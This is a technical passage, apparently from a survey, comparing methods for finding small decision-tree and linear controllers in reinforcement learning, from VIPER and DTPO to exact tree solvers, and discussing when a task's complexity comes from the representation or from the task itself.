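On the frozen lake, VIPER wasted part of its tree on squares that the tree never reaches. Imitation can also waste leaves on choices that don't affect the return. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) gives an example on a two-by-two grid. The goal is the lower right cell. Once the robot arrives, it stays there and earns 1 per step, whatever action it takes. If an episode lasts 100 steps and starts in each cell equally often, the best possible average return is 99.

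A tree with one test can earn this by going right in the left column and down in the right column. An optimal teacher may take any action in the goal cell, since all are equally good there. Suppose it goes left there, right in the lower left cell, and down in both upper cells. In four episodes, one starting in each cell, it spends 396 of 400 steps in the goal cell. CART therefore fits the first tree below, although the second is better.

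| Tree with one test | Agreement on the teacher's states | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the left column, left in the right column | 99.5% | 49.75 |
| Right in the left column, down in the right column | 0.75% | 99 |

With the first tree, a robot that starts in an upper cell moves back and forth between the two upper cells forever. The DAgger loop does not repair this, because the goal cell always supplies more examples than any cell that shares its leaf. If the teacher had happened to go down in the goal cell, the result would have been the optimal tree.

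In 100 runs on this grid, Kohler and colleagues found that VIPER almost always produced an optimal tree when the teacher broke ties at random. It did so less often when the teacher always took the first tied action in its list. With exact action values, VIPER would ignore the goal cell, where the choice of action makes no difference, so errors in the learned values probably caused the extra failures.

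Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, grow the tree based on how much value each action would lose, rather than how often the tree disagrees with the teacher. In the grid, this would let the upper right cell decide the action for the right column, and the tree would choose to move down. But their method adds up the losses on the teacher's recorded states, and a small tree soon leaves those states. They acknowledge that using lost value alone works only for large trees, so they also penalise disagreement.

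Copying an optimal policy can waste leaves even without ties. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, describe a slippery maze with a unique optimal policy, which reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average. A tree needs four levels of tests to represent it. The best tree with two levels takes 13.3 steps, only 4% more, because it avoids a difficult corner where the optimal policy needs many different actions. A method that only tries to copy the optimal policy does not favor this detour.

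### Computing the best tree of a given size

If an engineer can list every state and every transition probability, a solver can search for the tree with the highest return. The solver of Vos and Verwer, OMDT, is built around a quantity x(s, a), which measures how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later steps counting slightly less. The return is the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a), where r is the reward. The visits must also balance in every state:

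Σ_a x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a} P(s | s′, a) x(s′, a).

The left side counts departures from s. The right side adds p₀(s), the probability of starting in s, to the arrivals from other states, which are discounted by γ = 0.99. Further yes-or-no variables set the test at each node and the action at each leaf, and x(s, a) must be 0 if the tree would not take action a in s. States that the tree never reaches add nothing to the return, so using leaves to handle them would not improve it.

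The solver reports the best tree so far and an upper bound on the return of any tree of that size. If the two are equal, the tree is optimal. Vos and Verwer ran it for two hours on 13 tasks with 16 to 2,424 states, allowing at most seven tests per tree, and gave VIPER a perfect teacher. OMDT beat VIPER on eight tasks, tied on three and lost on two. After five minutes, it was still behind on about half of the tasks.

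These results divide VIPER's shortfall into two parts. On their scale from 0 (random) to 1 (optimal), the gap between VIPER and the best tree comes from the search, and the gap between the best tree and 1 comes from the size limit.

| Task | VIPER | Best tree found | Lost to search | Lost to size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 by 4 | 0.67 | 0.96 (proved optimal) | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Frozen lake, 8 by 8 | 0.83 | 0.95 (proved optimal) | 0.12 | 0.05 |
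| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 0.19 | 0.68 | at least 0.49 | at most 0.32 |
| Rebooting computers in a tree-shaped network | 0.57 | 0.70 | at least 0.13 | at most 0.30 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 0.80 | 0.80 (VIPER's own; OMDT reached 0.43) | at most 0.20 | at most 0.20 |

OMDT proved its tree optimal on seven of the 13 tasks, but it ran out of time on all five tasks where its tree scored far below 1. A better tree with seven tests may exist for those five tasks, so the low scores do not show that seven tests are too few. Only the upper bound on the score of any such tree could show that.

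Andriushchenko and colleagues built a faster solver, dtPaynt, which rules out many trees at once:

1. Take a set of trees, starting with all trees of the allowed depth.
2. In each state, allow every action that at least one of these trees would take, and compute the best policy under these looser rules. No tree in the set can beat it.
3. If this policy is no better than the best tree found so far, discard the whole set.
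4. Otherwise, ask a second solver whether a tree in the set represents the policy exactly. If so, record that tree.
5. If not, divide the set in two and repeat from step 2 for each half.

The comparison between OMDT and dtPaynt covered 21 tasks at tree depths from one to eight, with 20 minutes per run. The solvers performed similarly on the ten smaller tasks. On the eleven larger ones, with up to 10,000 states, OMDT did not beat dtPaynt at any depth, and on three of them dtPaynt came within 1% of the optimum while OMDT barely improved on a single-leaf tree. Both solvers usually ran out of time, so most of these trees are the best found but not proved optimal. For the 12 by 12 frozen lake, dtPaynt found no near-optimal tree at any depth up to eight.

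dtPaynt can also shrink a tree that is too large to optimise as a whole, by replacing one subtree at a time. For a network protocol with 1.5 million states, this cut an exact copy of the optimal policy from 236 tests to 22 in half an hour, with a loss of less than 1%. Some results on other very large models are less impressive than they look. A leaf whose action is unavailable picks an available one at random, and on two models this made a tree with no tests optimal.

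Most simulators provide no list of states or probabilities. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) needs only a deterministic simulator in which to run candidate trees. The engineer first chooses a grid of thresholds. Ten thresholds for each of cart-pole's four variables give 40 possible tests. With two actions, a fixed tree shape with three tests has 40³ × 2⁴ versions, or about a million, and one with seven tests has about 4 × 10¹³.

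The search skips trees that cannot change the outcome. If a tree tests whether a speed is at least 1, and no speed between 1 and 2 occurs in its episode, raising the threshold to 2 would produce the same episode. Demirović and colleagues report that this can make the search about ten times faster or more. The tree it finds is optimal only for the chosen thresholds and starting states, so it may still fail from other starting states.

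### Training the tree on its own return

Larger tasks call for methods that improve a tree gradually. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, introduce DTPO, which needs no teacher:

1. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps. Each leaf gives a probability for every action.
2. Estimate how much better or worse each chosen action was than the tree's average in that state.
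3. Raise the probabilities of the better actions and lower those of the worse ones.
4. Fit a new tree to the changed probabilities with CART, and keep it if it improves the training objective.
5. Repeat 1,500 times, regularly testing a version that always takes each leaf's most probable action, and return the best of these.

CART still chooses each split greedily, but it can replace earlier splits in every round. On 17 tasks, with trees limited to 16 leaves, VIPER had the higher average return on ten and DTPO on seven, though some differences were small. The table shows six of the clearest differences. VIPER's teacher was a network trained by Q-learning, while DTPO is more closely related to policy gradient methods.

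| Task | Q-learning network | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | Policy-gradient network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation in three dimensions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.3 | 53.2 |
| Tiger hunting an antelope | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cart-pole | 306 | 367 | 494 | 493 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Pendulum with two torques | −154 | −207 | −628 | −149 |

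VIPER's failures on the first three tasks are weak evidence against imitation, because its teacher was poor. Tic-tac-toe is better evidence for direct training, since VIPER had a nearly perfect teacher and still missed a tree that DTPO found. On the frozen lake, DTPO and the policy-gradient network both failed, probably because neither reached the goal often enough to learn from it. On Pendulum, the policy-gradient network did well and VIPER found a good tree with at most 16 leaves, so DTPO's poor result was a search failure.

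SYMPOL, the straight-through method of Marton and colleagues, did better than distillation on some tasks. On the continuous version of Pendulum, its trees scored −323, while distilled trees with up to eight levels scored −854. SYMPOL's trees had at most seven levels, so the distilled trees were large enough to do as well. On Lunar Lander, SYMPOL scored −57 and the distilled trees scored −150. The distilled trees were slightly ahead on Acrobot (−75 against −80) and continuous Mountain Car (96 against 94), but they were much larger, averaging 292 nodes across all tasks against SYMPOL's 50.

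SYMPOL probably missed a better Pendulum tree too. A tree for the two-torque version also works in the continuous version, because both torques are available there. If the rewards and starting states are the same, VIPER's small tree would score about −207 there. Imitation and direct training rank in opposite orders in the two studies, on nearly the same task, so an engineer has reason to try both.

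### Why direct training also fails

An older method, which Nicholay Topin and others introduced in 2021, makes growing the tree part of the task. At each control step, the controller starts with no information about the state. It can either check something about the state, such as whether the robot is in the left column, or take an action. Each check brings a small reward or penalty ζ, which controls how large the tree becomes. Taking an action erases the results of all the checks.

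A policy for this task is a decision tree if it always makes the same choice after the same answers. Kohler and colleagues point out that finding such a policy means finding a deterministic, memoryless policy for a system whose state is partly hidden, which is known to be NP-hard. Each node makes one choice for many states, and the value of that choice depends on how often each state occurs, which depends on the actions at the other leaves. Changing one node can therefore change the values of all the others, which disrupts methods that learn the value of each choice separately.

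They tested this on the four-cell grid. With ζ = 0.5 and discounted rewards, the optimal tree has one test and a value of about 74, while the best single leaf has a value of about 50. Nearly all of 100 Q-learning runs still ended with a single leaf. Over a wide range of training settings, Q-learning found the optimal tree in 3% of runs, whereas with access to the full state it found an optimal policy in 50%. Variants with access to the hidden state during training did better but still failed in most runs.

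When actions had no effect on the next state, as in ordinary classification, the same algorithms consistently found the optimal tree. This supports the explanation, because the choices at one leaf then no longer influence which states the other leaves receive.

Approximation errors, like hidden states, can prevent training from finding a good tree. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) used seven classification tasks, each with 16 points and two variables, that a tree with three tests solves perfectly. Training with neural networks did not reliably find these trees. A version that stored the policy in a table and computed all values exactly always did, so approximation errors caused the failures.

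On cart-pole with 200 steps and at most two levels of tests, direct training by Topin's method was much less reliable than imitation. Its best settings averaged 139 over 20 runs. One run produced a tree that scored 175, but the most common tree scored 12. A typical imitated tree scored 185, and the best VIPER tree scored 200. Kohler and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on imitation or on methods that adjust a whole tree, such as DTPO and SYMPOL. These methods avoid the question-by-question task, but each leaf must still assign one action to many states, so part of the difficulty probably remains.

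### Programs written by language models

Language models are another way to search for programs. They produced the maze solver in Rajabpour et al. and the first draft of the Seaquest rules in Emunds et al.

Neither study ran an older program search on the same task in the same language, so these results do not show that language models find programs that older searches missed. In the maze, much of the gain may come from using Python, which can store a queue. A fairer test would be whether a language model, given the building blocks of the 2018 racing programs, can write a program that laps Aalborg in less than 159 seconds. Cart-pole would be a poor test because the model's training data probably included solutions to it.

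An engineer can still use programs generated by a language model as evidence. If one of the allowed size gets a higher reward than the distilled program, the earlier search missed a better program, however the new one was produced. If the language model finds nothing better, that is only weak evidence that no better program exists.

### A test procedure

The following procedure starts with the checks that take the least work. The engineer should keep the inputs, the size limit and the kind of split fixed until step 6, and measure every return in the full simulator on episodes not used for training or selection.

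1. Measure the teacher's return. If it is too low, train a better teacher first, or go directly to step 4.
2. Repeat the distillation with at least 20 random seeds, breaking the teacher's ties at random, and keep the best tree.
3. Distill a tree with four times as many leaves and prune it to the size limit, using return to decide what to cut.
4. Train trees directly with DTPO or SYMPOL, again with at least 20 seeds.
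5. Build a coarse model of the task with at most about 10,000 states. Run OMDT or dtPaynt on it, and record the best tree and any upper bound.
6. Train trees of about the same size with oblique splits or linear leaves.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A tree from steps 2 to 5 earns clearly more | The original search failed. Use the better tree. |
| The upper bound from step 5 is below the required return | The size limit is too low for the coarse model, and probably for the full task if the model is accurate. |
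| Only step 6 produces a good tree | The original kind of tree is probably the limit, although a better search might still find one. |
| No step produces a good tree | The cause remains open. |

Twenty seeds are a minimum. Only 2 of the 30 state machines for the parking task solved every test case. At that success rate, all 20 runs would fail about a quarter of the time, and an engineer would need 44 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. At the 3% rate from the four-cell grid, the same chance would take 99 runs. No number of failed runs can replace a bound that holds for any search, whether an upper bound or a lower bound on size, such as the counting argument for trees over pixels.

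## Tasks that may need a complex controller in any representation

A size bound for one kind of tree does not apply to other kinds of student. If every good axis-aligned tree for a task has thousands of leaves, the cause may be the representation, in which case the policy would be short in another language. The cause may also be the task itself, in which case any student will need more leaves, weights, running time or proof steps.

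### How the language sets the size

The size of a controller depends on its representation. The rule "push right if x₁ is less than x₂" takes one oblique split, many axis-aligned splits that approximate the diagonal boundary in steps, or one short line in almost any programming language. An engineer can shorten any policy by adding the whole policy to the language as a single instruction. The racing programs of Verma and colleagues were short partly for this reason, since the PID controllers supplied as building blocks handled most of the driving. A claim that a task is complex "in any representation" therefore needs a list of permitted instructions, fixed before anyone knows the solution.

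The shortest programs for a policy in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant. A Python program, for example, can run in another such language if it is bundled with a Python interpreter, whose length is the same for every program. This bound does not apply to decision trees, which have no loops and so may be exponentially longer than programs for the same policy.

### One linear formula for a walking robot

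Simulated robots provide the best evidence for blaming the representation. Kohler and colleagues could not control Walker2d or Hopper with 64-node trees, even though the trees could test differences between pairs of variables. A linear policy, which is a tree with no tests and a single linear leaf, can control them. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained linear policies that set each motor's torque to a weighted sum of the sensor readings plus a constant. They also trained a slightly richer kind of policy, which applies a linear formula to randomly chosen sine functions of the readings. The table compares the returns of both kinds of policy with published results for neural networks.

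| Robot | Linear | Linear on sine functions | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant (four legs) | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) found linear policies with an even simpler method. It starts with every weight at zero and draws random changes to the weights. It runs one episode with each change added and one with it subtracted, then moves the weights towards the changes that earned more. The policies reached the usual reward thresholds on all six robots. On HalfCheetah, they earned 5,024 with 102 weights, one for each pairing of 17 readings and six motors. Ringer and Tokic's tree with up to 1,024 leaves earned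 almost exactly the same, though probably on a different version of the task.

Good linear policies can be hard to find. On Walker2d, only about 20 of 100 training runs succeeded. On Humanoid, Mania and colleagues had no success until they rescaled the sensor readings to a common spread, which changes the search but keeps the policy linear. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) trained linear policies by imitation and did not reach competitive returns on Ant or Humanoid within a reasonable time. Good linear policies exist for both robots, so the search failed to find them.

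These results also make walking look simpler than it is. On HalfCheetah, a neural policy earned about 11,500 after the same number of training steps, more than twice the linear policy's return. The humanoid receives 5 points for every step it stays upright, so it can earn almost 5,000 by standing still. Some of the linear policies hopped on one leg or walked backwards. Recht argues in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that these benchmarks have more to do with exploiting approximations in the MuJoCo simulator than with learning reasonable ways to walk.

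The episodes also start with the robot upright and close to its normal stride. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that a small push made the trained walker fall, and that it could not get up. When they trained it from a wider range of starting positions, including some on the ground, a linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient than that of a network or a policy with 500 sine functions. How complex a controller the robot needs can therefore depend on its starting position. An engineer who enlarges S₀ to make a safety proof more useful may also need a more complex student.

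### Fifteen students on the same tasks

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* compares 15 variants of student policy, including linear policies, axis-aligned and oblique trees with 4 to 128 nodes, and small neural networks. The researchers distilled about 40,000 policies for classic control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games with object lists as input. They rewrote the best ones as plain Python with every operation written out, to compare program size and time per decision across variants.

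No type of student was best on every task. Networks matched their teachers most often on the classic tasks, and trees did so on Atari. A small network had the best balance between return and simplicity on LunarLander, and a tree had the best balance on Pong. An engineer who had tried only one type would have blamed one of these two tasks for a problem caused by the representation.

None of the students solved Seaquest, which has 180 input variables in this study. This result most resembles an intrinsic limit, but the researchers tried only certain student types and sizes. Solving the game required a score of 2,000 points. In a different setup, Emunds and colleagues reported 2,229 points for four rules that choose among neural skills.

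The study also trained a model to predict the complexity of the best policies from features of the task. The number of state variables accounted for 81% of the model's feature importance for decision time and 36% for text size. This is partly because an ordinary linear or network student has a weight for every input, useful or not. The number of inputs also depends on how the engineer describes the state, so it is a poor measure of the task's complexity.

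### A best policy with exponentially many pieces

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the best argument for blaming the task. They constructed a system with very simple physics whose best policy is extremely complex. The state s is a number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions:

- action 0 gives s′ = 2s mod 1,
- action 1 gives s′ = 2s + 2^(−H) mod 1,

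where "mod 1" removes the whole-number part. A step earns a reward of 1 if s is at least 1/2, and action 1 has a small cost. Later rewards count less by a factor γ per step, and H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. Drawn as a graph, the effect of each action has at most three straight pieces.

In binary, doubling s moves its digits one place to the left and drops the first. The reward depends on the first digit, which is 1 when s is at least 1/2. Action 1 also adds 1 to digit H of the new state. If that digit would have been 0, it becomes 1, and after H − 1 more steps it reaches the front and yields a reward. The best policy therefore takes action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of the current state is 0.

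With H = 4, for example, the state 0.375 is 0.01100 in binary. The fifth digit after the point is 0, so the policy takes action 1 and reaches 0.8125. The state 0.40625 is 0.01101, whose fifth digit is 1, so the policy takes action 0 and also reaches 0.8125. The best action changes at every multiple of 1/32, so the policy has 32 pieces. For any H, there are 2^(H+1) pieces: 2,048 for H = 10, about 2.1 million for H = 20, and 2.5 × 10³⁰ for H = 100. A tree with a fixed action at each leaf needs a leaf for each piece, and oblique splits don't help because the state has only one variable.

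Dong and colleagues also proved that any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92% of the best return needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. The theorem does not specify the growth rate, so it gives no minimum size for a particular horizon. A much smaller policy can be enough for a lower return. With γ = 0.99, a tree with a single leaf that always takes action 0 earns 50 on average, about 74% of the best policy's return of about 68.

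Even so, the result is a representational limit and not an intrinsic one. The whole policy fits in one line:

```
if digit H+1 of s is 0 then action 1 else action 0
```

If the inputs are the binary digits of s, a tree needs just one test. The theorem rules out compact piecewise linear policies, including moderately sized networks with a fixed number of layers, but not compact programs.

Complex best policies also occurred in randomly generated tasks. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 systems with a horizon of 10 and at most four straight pieces per action. In 8.6% of these systems, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. With a second generator, designed to produce more fluctuation, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of systems.

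For one system, whose best policy has 765 pieces, a network with 16,384 hidden units did not come close to the best return after a million training episodes. The paper attributes this to a lack of capacity. A one-layer network of that width can have 16,385 pieces. That is too few to represent the exact action values, which the network was trained to learn and which have about 40,000 pieces, but it is more than enough for the best policy. The network therefore probably failed at least partly because training did not find good enough weights.

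They also looked for this effect in realistic simulations, including a humanoid, a robot hand that turns a cube, and a robot arm that pushes and picks up objects. They found no task that a sufficiently large network seemed unable to represent. This doesn't settle whether a small tree could represent the same policies.

### Regions in explicit model predictive control

*Model predictive control* (MPC) provides examples closer to engineering practice. At every step, the controller uses a model of the system to plan the next N actions that minimize an objective function within set limits. It carries out the first action, then plans again. In *explicit* MPC, the engineer solves this planning problem in advance for all states and stores the resulting policy.

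If the model and limits are linear and the cost is quadratic, the exact policy is piecewise linear. For example, take one step of x′ = x + u, with cost x′² + u² and a force u between −1 and 1. The best force is u = −x/2 while x is between −2 and 2. Outside that range the force stays at its limit, so the policy has three regions. In general, for a given set of limits that the plan reaches, the best plan solves a set of linear equations and is therefore a linear function of the state. Each combination of limits can produce its own region. For one motor and N steps, each planned force can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which allows 3^N combinations before counting any limits on the state.

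*Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning* (Karg and Lucia, 2018) and *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates* (Mihai, Stoican and colleagues, 2025) give the following counts.

| System | Source | Planning steps | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two masses joined by springs | Karg and Lucia | 7 | 2,317 |
| Cart-pole, linear model | Karg and Lucia | 10 | 1,638 |
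| Benchmark example | Mihai and colleagues | 6 | 365 |
| The same | Mihai and colleagues | 10 | 2,521 |
| The same | Mihai and colleagues | 15 | 7,819 |
| Random system with four variables and two inputs | Mihai and colleagues | 11 | 57,982 |
| Another random system of the same size | Mihai and colleagues | 15 | 16,101 |

A decision tree with one test earns full return on cart-pole, and an optimal MPC policy for the same system has 1,638 regions, but the two solve different problems. The tree only has to keep the pole up, whereas the MPC policy has to bring the pole and cart to rest in the middle, minimize its objective function, and stay within limits on angle, speed and position.

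In the benchmark example, the growth in regions slows as the controller plans further ahead. Going from six to seven planning steps adds 87% more regions, while going from 14 to 15 adds 17%. At 15 steps, the algorithm examined 1.23 million combinations of limits, and only 0.64% of them produced a region. Papers on explicit MPC often describe the growth as exponential, which may be true in the worst case. The number of regions may grow faster when connected subsystems are added than when planning steps are. *Explicit Distributed MPC* (2026) reports exponential growth as the number of subsystems increased from two to five.

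The number of regions also depends on how the engineer describes the problem. *On Linear Critical-Region Boundaries in Continuous-Time Multiparametric Optimal Control* (2026) explains that dividing the same period into finer time steps typically multiplies the regions, because every new step brings new combinations of limits. Without time steps, the number can be very small. *On Exact Critical-Region Boundaries in Continuous-Time Multiparametric Optimal Control Problems* (2026) describes an evaporator whose optimal policy has seven regions. However, four of the eight boundaries are curved, and finding each point on them requires solving a separate set of equations.

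An oblique tree with linear leaves can store an explicit MPC policy exactly, but building one takes a lot of computation. Karg and Lucia could not compute such trees for three or more planning steps with a standard toolbox, so they trained neural networks to imitate the policy instead. For cart-pole, a network with six layers of ten units took 4.8 kB, compared with 445 kB for the exact policy, and brought the system to rest only 3.8% more slowly. This suggests that the exact policy needed most of its many regions only to be exactly optimal.

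### Short text, many pieces

Karg and Lucia's network is small because each layer reuses the pieces that earlier layers created. A short program can do the same. The one below folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches it back to full length, n times over:

```
repeat n times:
    if x > 0.5 then x = 1 - x
    x = 2 * x
if x > 0.5 then push right else push left
```

Each fold doubles the number of straight pieces, so n folds give 2ⁿ. With n = 20, the action changes 1,048,576 times between 0 and 1, so an axis-aligned tree needs more than a million leaves. Increasing n from 10 to 20 doubles the program's running time but leaves its length unchanged.

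This program is short enough for a person to read in a minute, but a verifier that follows sets of states may need far longer, because the action changes about 1,049 times within an interval only 0.001 wide. Verification time depends on how many of these changes the verifier's sets meet, so it would be short if the system stayed within one piece.

A policy with many regions isn't always hard to prove stable. In model predictive control, one standard argument covers all the regions together. The engineer chooses the terminal cost and the set of permitted final states so that a simple backup controller can take over at the end of the plan. After one step, the rest of the old plan plus one backup action is still a valid plan, and its cost is lower than the old plan's. The new best plan has a cost no higher than that, so the best cost falls at every step until the system reaches the target. This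 best cost therefore acts as a Lyapunov function, however many regions the policy has.

This argument depends on the controller choosing the best plan, so it does not apply to an imitation. Karg and Lucia did not try to prove that their networks were stable and tested them statistically instead. For cart-pole, they found a set containing about 53% of the starting states that the exact controller handles safely. From that set, the network stays within all limits with a probability of at least 97%, at over 99.9% confidence. The network is about 90 times smaller than the exact controller but lacks its general proof.

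### Safe policies can be much simpler than optimal ones

If the engineer needs only a safe policy, many policies may qualify, and the simplest may be tiny. In an example from *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020), a controller must keep all ten rooms of a building within a temperature range, using heaters in two of them. Another tool had already computed a table of 52,488 state-action pairs, which lists every action proved safe in each state. Ashok and colleagues turned this table into axis-aligned trees in three ways.

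| What the tree has to reproduce | Tests |
|---|---|
| Every safe action in each state | 8,648 |
| One safe action per state, chosen beforehand | 2,703 |
| Any one safe action per state, chosen while the tree grows | 3 |

The smallest tree keeps the safety guarantee because all its actions come from the table. It uses the temperature in only two rooms, so the building could operate without the other eight sensors. Before splitting a group of states, the algorithm assigns each state whichever of its safe actions is most common in the group. This method produced trees with fewer than ten tests in five of the eight case studies that offered a choice of actions.

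Ordinary distillation resembles the middle row, so some of a distilled tree's complexity may come from arbitrary choices by the teacher. An engineer can reduce this complexity by giving the tree-growing algorithm a list of acceptable actions for each state, such as every action whose estimated value is within a small margin of the best. Because these values are estimates, the resulting tree would still need its own proof, unlike the heating controller.

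Relaxing the requirement does not always help this much. Dong and colleagues' task still needs exponentially many linear pieces at 92% of the best return, while a small maze studied by Andriushchenko and colleagues needed half as many levels of tests once the policy could be 4% slower. Engineers have to measure, for each task, how much a lower required return reduces the controller's size.

### What a proof of an intrinsic limit would have to show

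A meaningful limit on a controller's complexity must restrict its running time as well as the length of its text. For any task with a short simulator and a finite list of actions, a short program can control the task optimally by simulating every possible sequence of actions from the current state and taking the first action of the best one. (If the outcomes are random, the program averages over them.) On cart-pole with 200 steps left, this program would have to check 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, sequences before each push, which makes it far too slow to use.

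Dong and colleagues show how an engineer can store a simpler value function by planning further ahead. In their constructed task, a controller that plans k steps ahead needs a stored value function with only 2^(H−k+1) pieces. Each extra step of planning halves the number of pieces but doubles the number of sequences that a simple planner has to check. The one-line rule that reads a binary digit needs neither the many pieces nor the search, so this tradeoff fits the view that the task is to blame but does not prove that the complexity is unavoidable.

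A proof of an intrinsic limit would therefore need to do the following:

1. State the inputs, the starting states, the horizon and the return or safety that the policy must achieve.
2. Fix a general language with arithmetic, loops and memory, and count any special instructions as part of the program.
3. Limit the length of the program and its running time per decision.
4. Show that *every* program within these limits misses the requirement, including programs that are far from optimal but might be good enough.
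5. If the claim is about verification, show that every adequate policy is expensive to prove safe by any of the permitted proof methods.

Nobody has done this for any of the robots or games discussed so far. Region counts in explicit MPC describe one exact policy in one format, so they do not meet the second or fourth condition. The failures on Seaquest involve only a few kinds of student model and one family of training methods.

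Intrinsic limits do exist, however, and a simple example satisfies the first four conditions. Suppose a robot passes 1,000 numbered junctions. At each one, a coin flip decided in advance whether left or right is safe, and the robot sees only the junction's number. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible layouts, and each needs a different policy. Fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs are shorter than 990 bits, so they can solve fewer than one layout in 1,000. For nearly all layouts, every safe policy therefore needs at least 990 bits in any language chosen before the coin flips. Even if the robot is allowed up to 100 wrong turns, nearly all layouts still need more than 500 bits.

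A real counterpart would be a delivery robot that has to know which streets are one-way. It must store that information in any representation. But this kind of complexity need not make verification hard, because an engineer can keep the map in a table and check its entries one at a time. A thousand independent entries need a thousand checks, whereas verifying the four-line folding program can require considering a million pieces.
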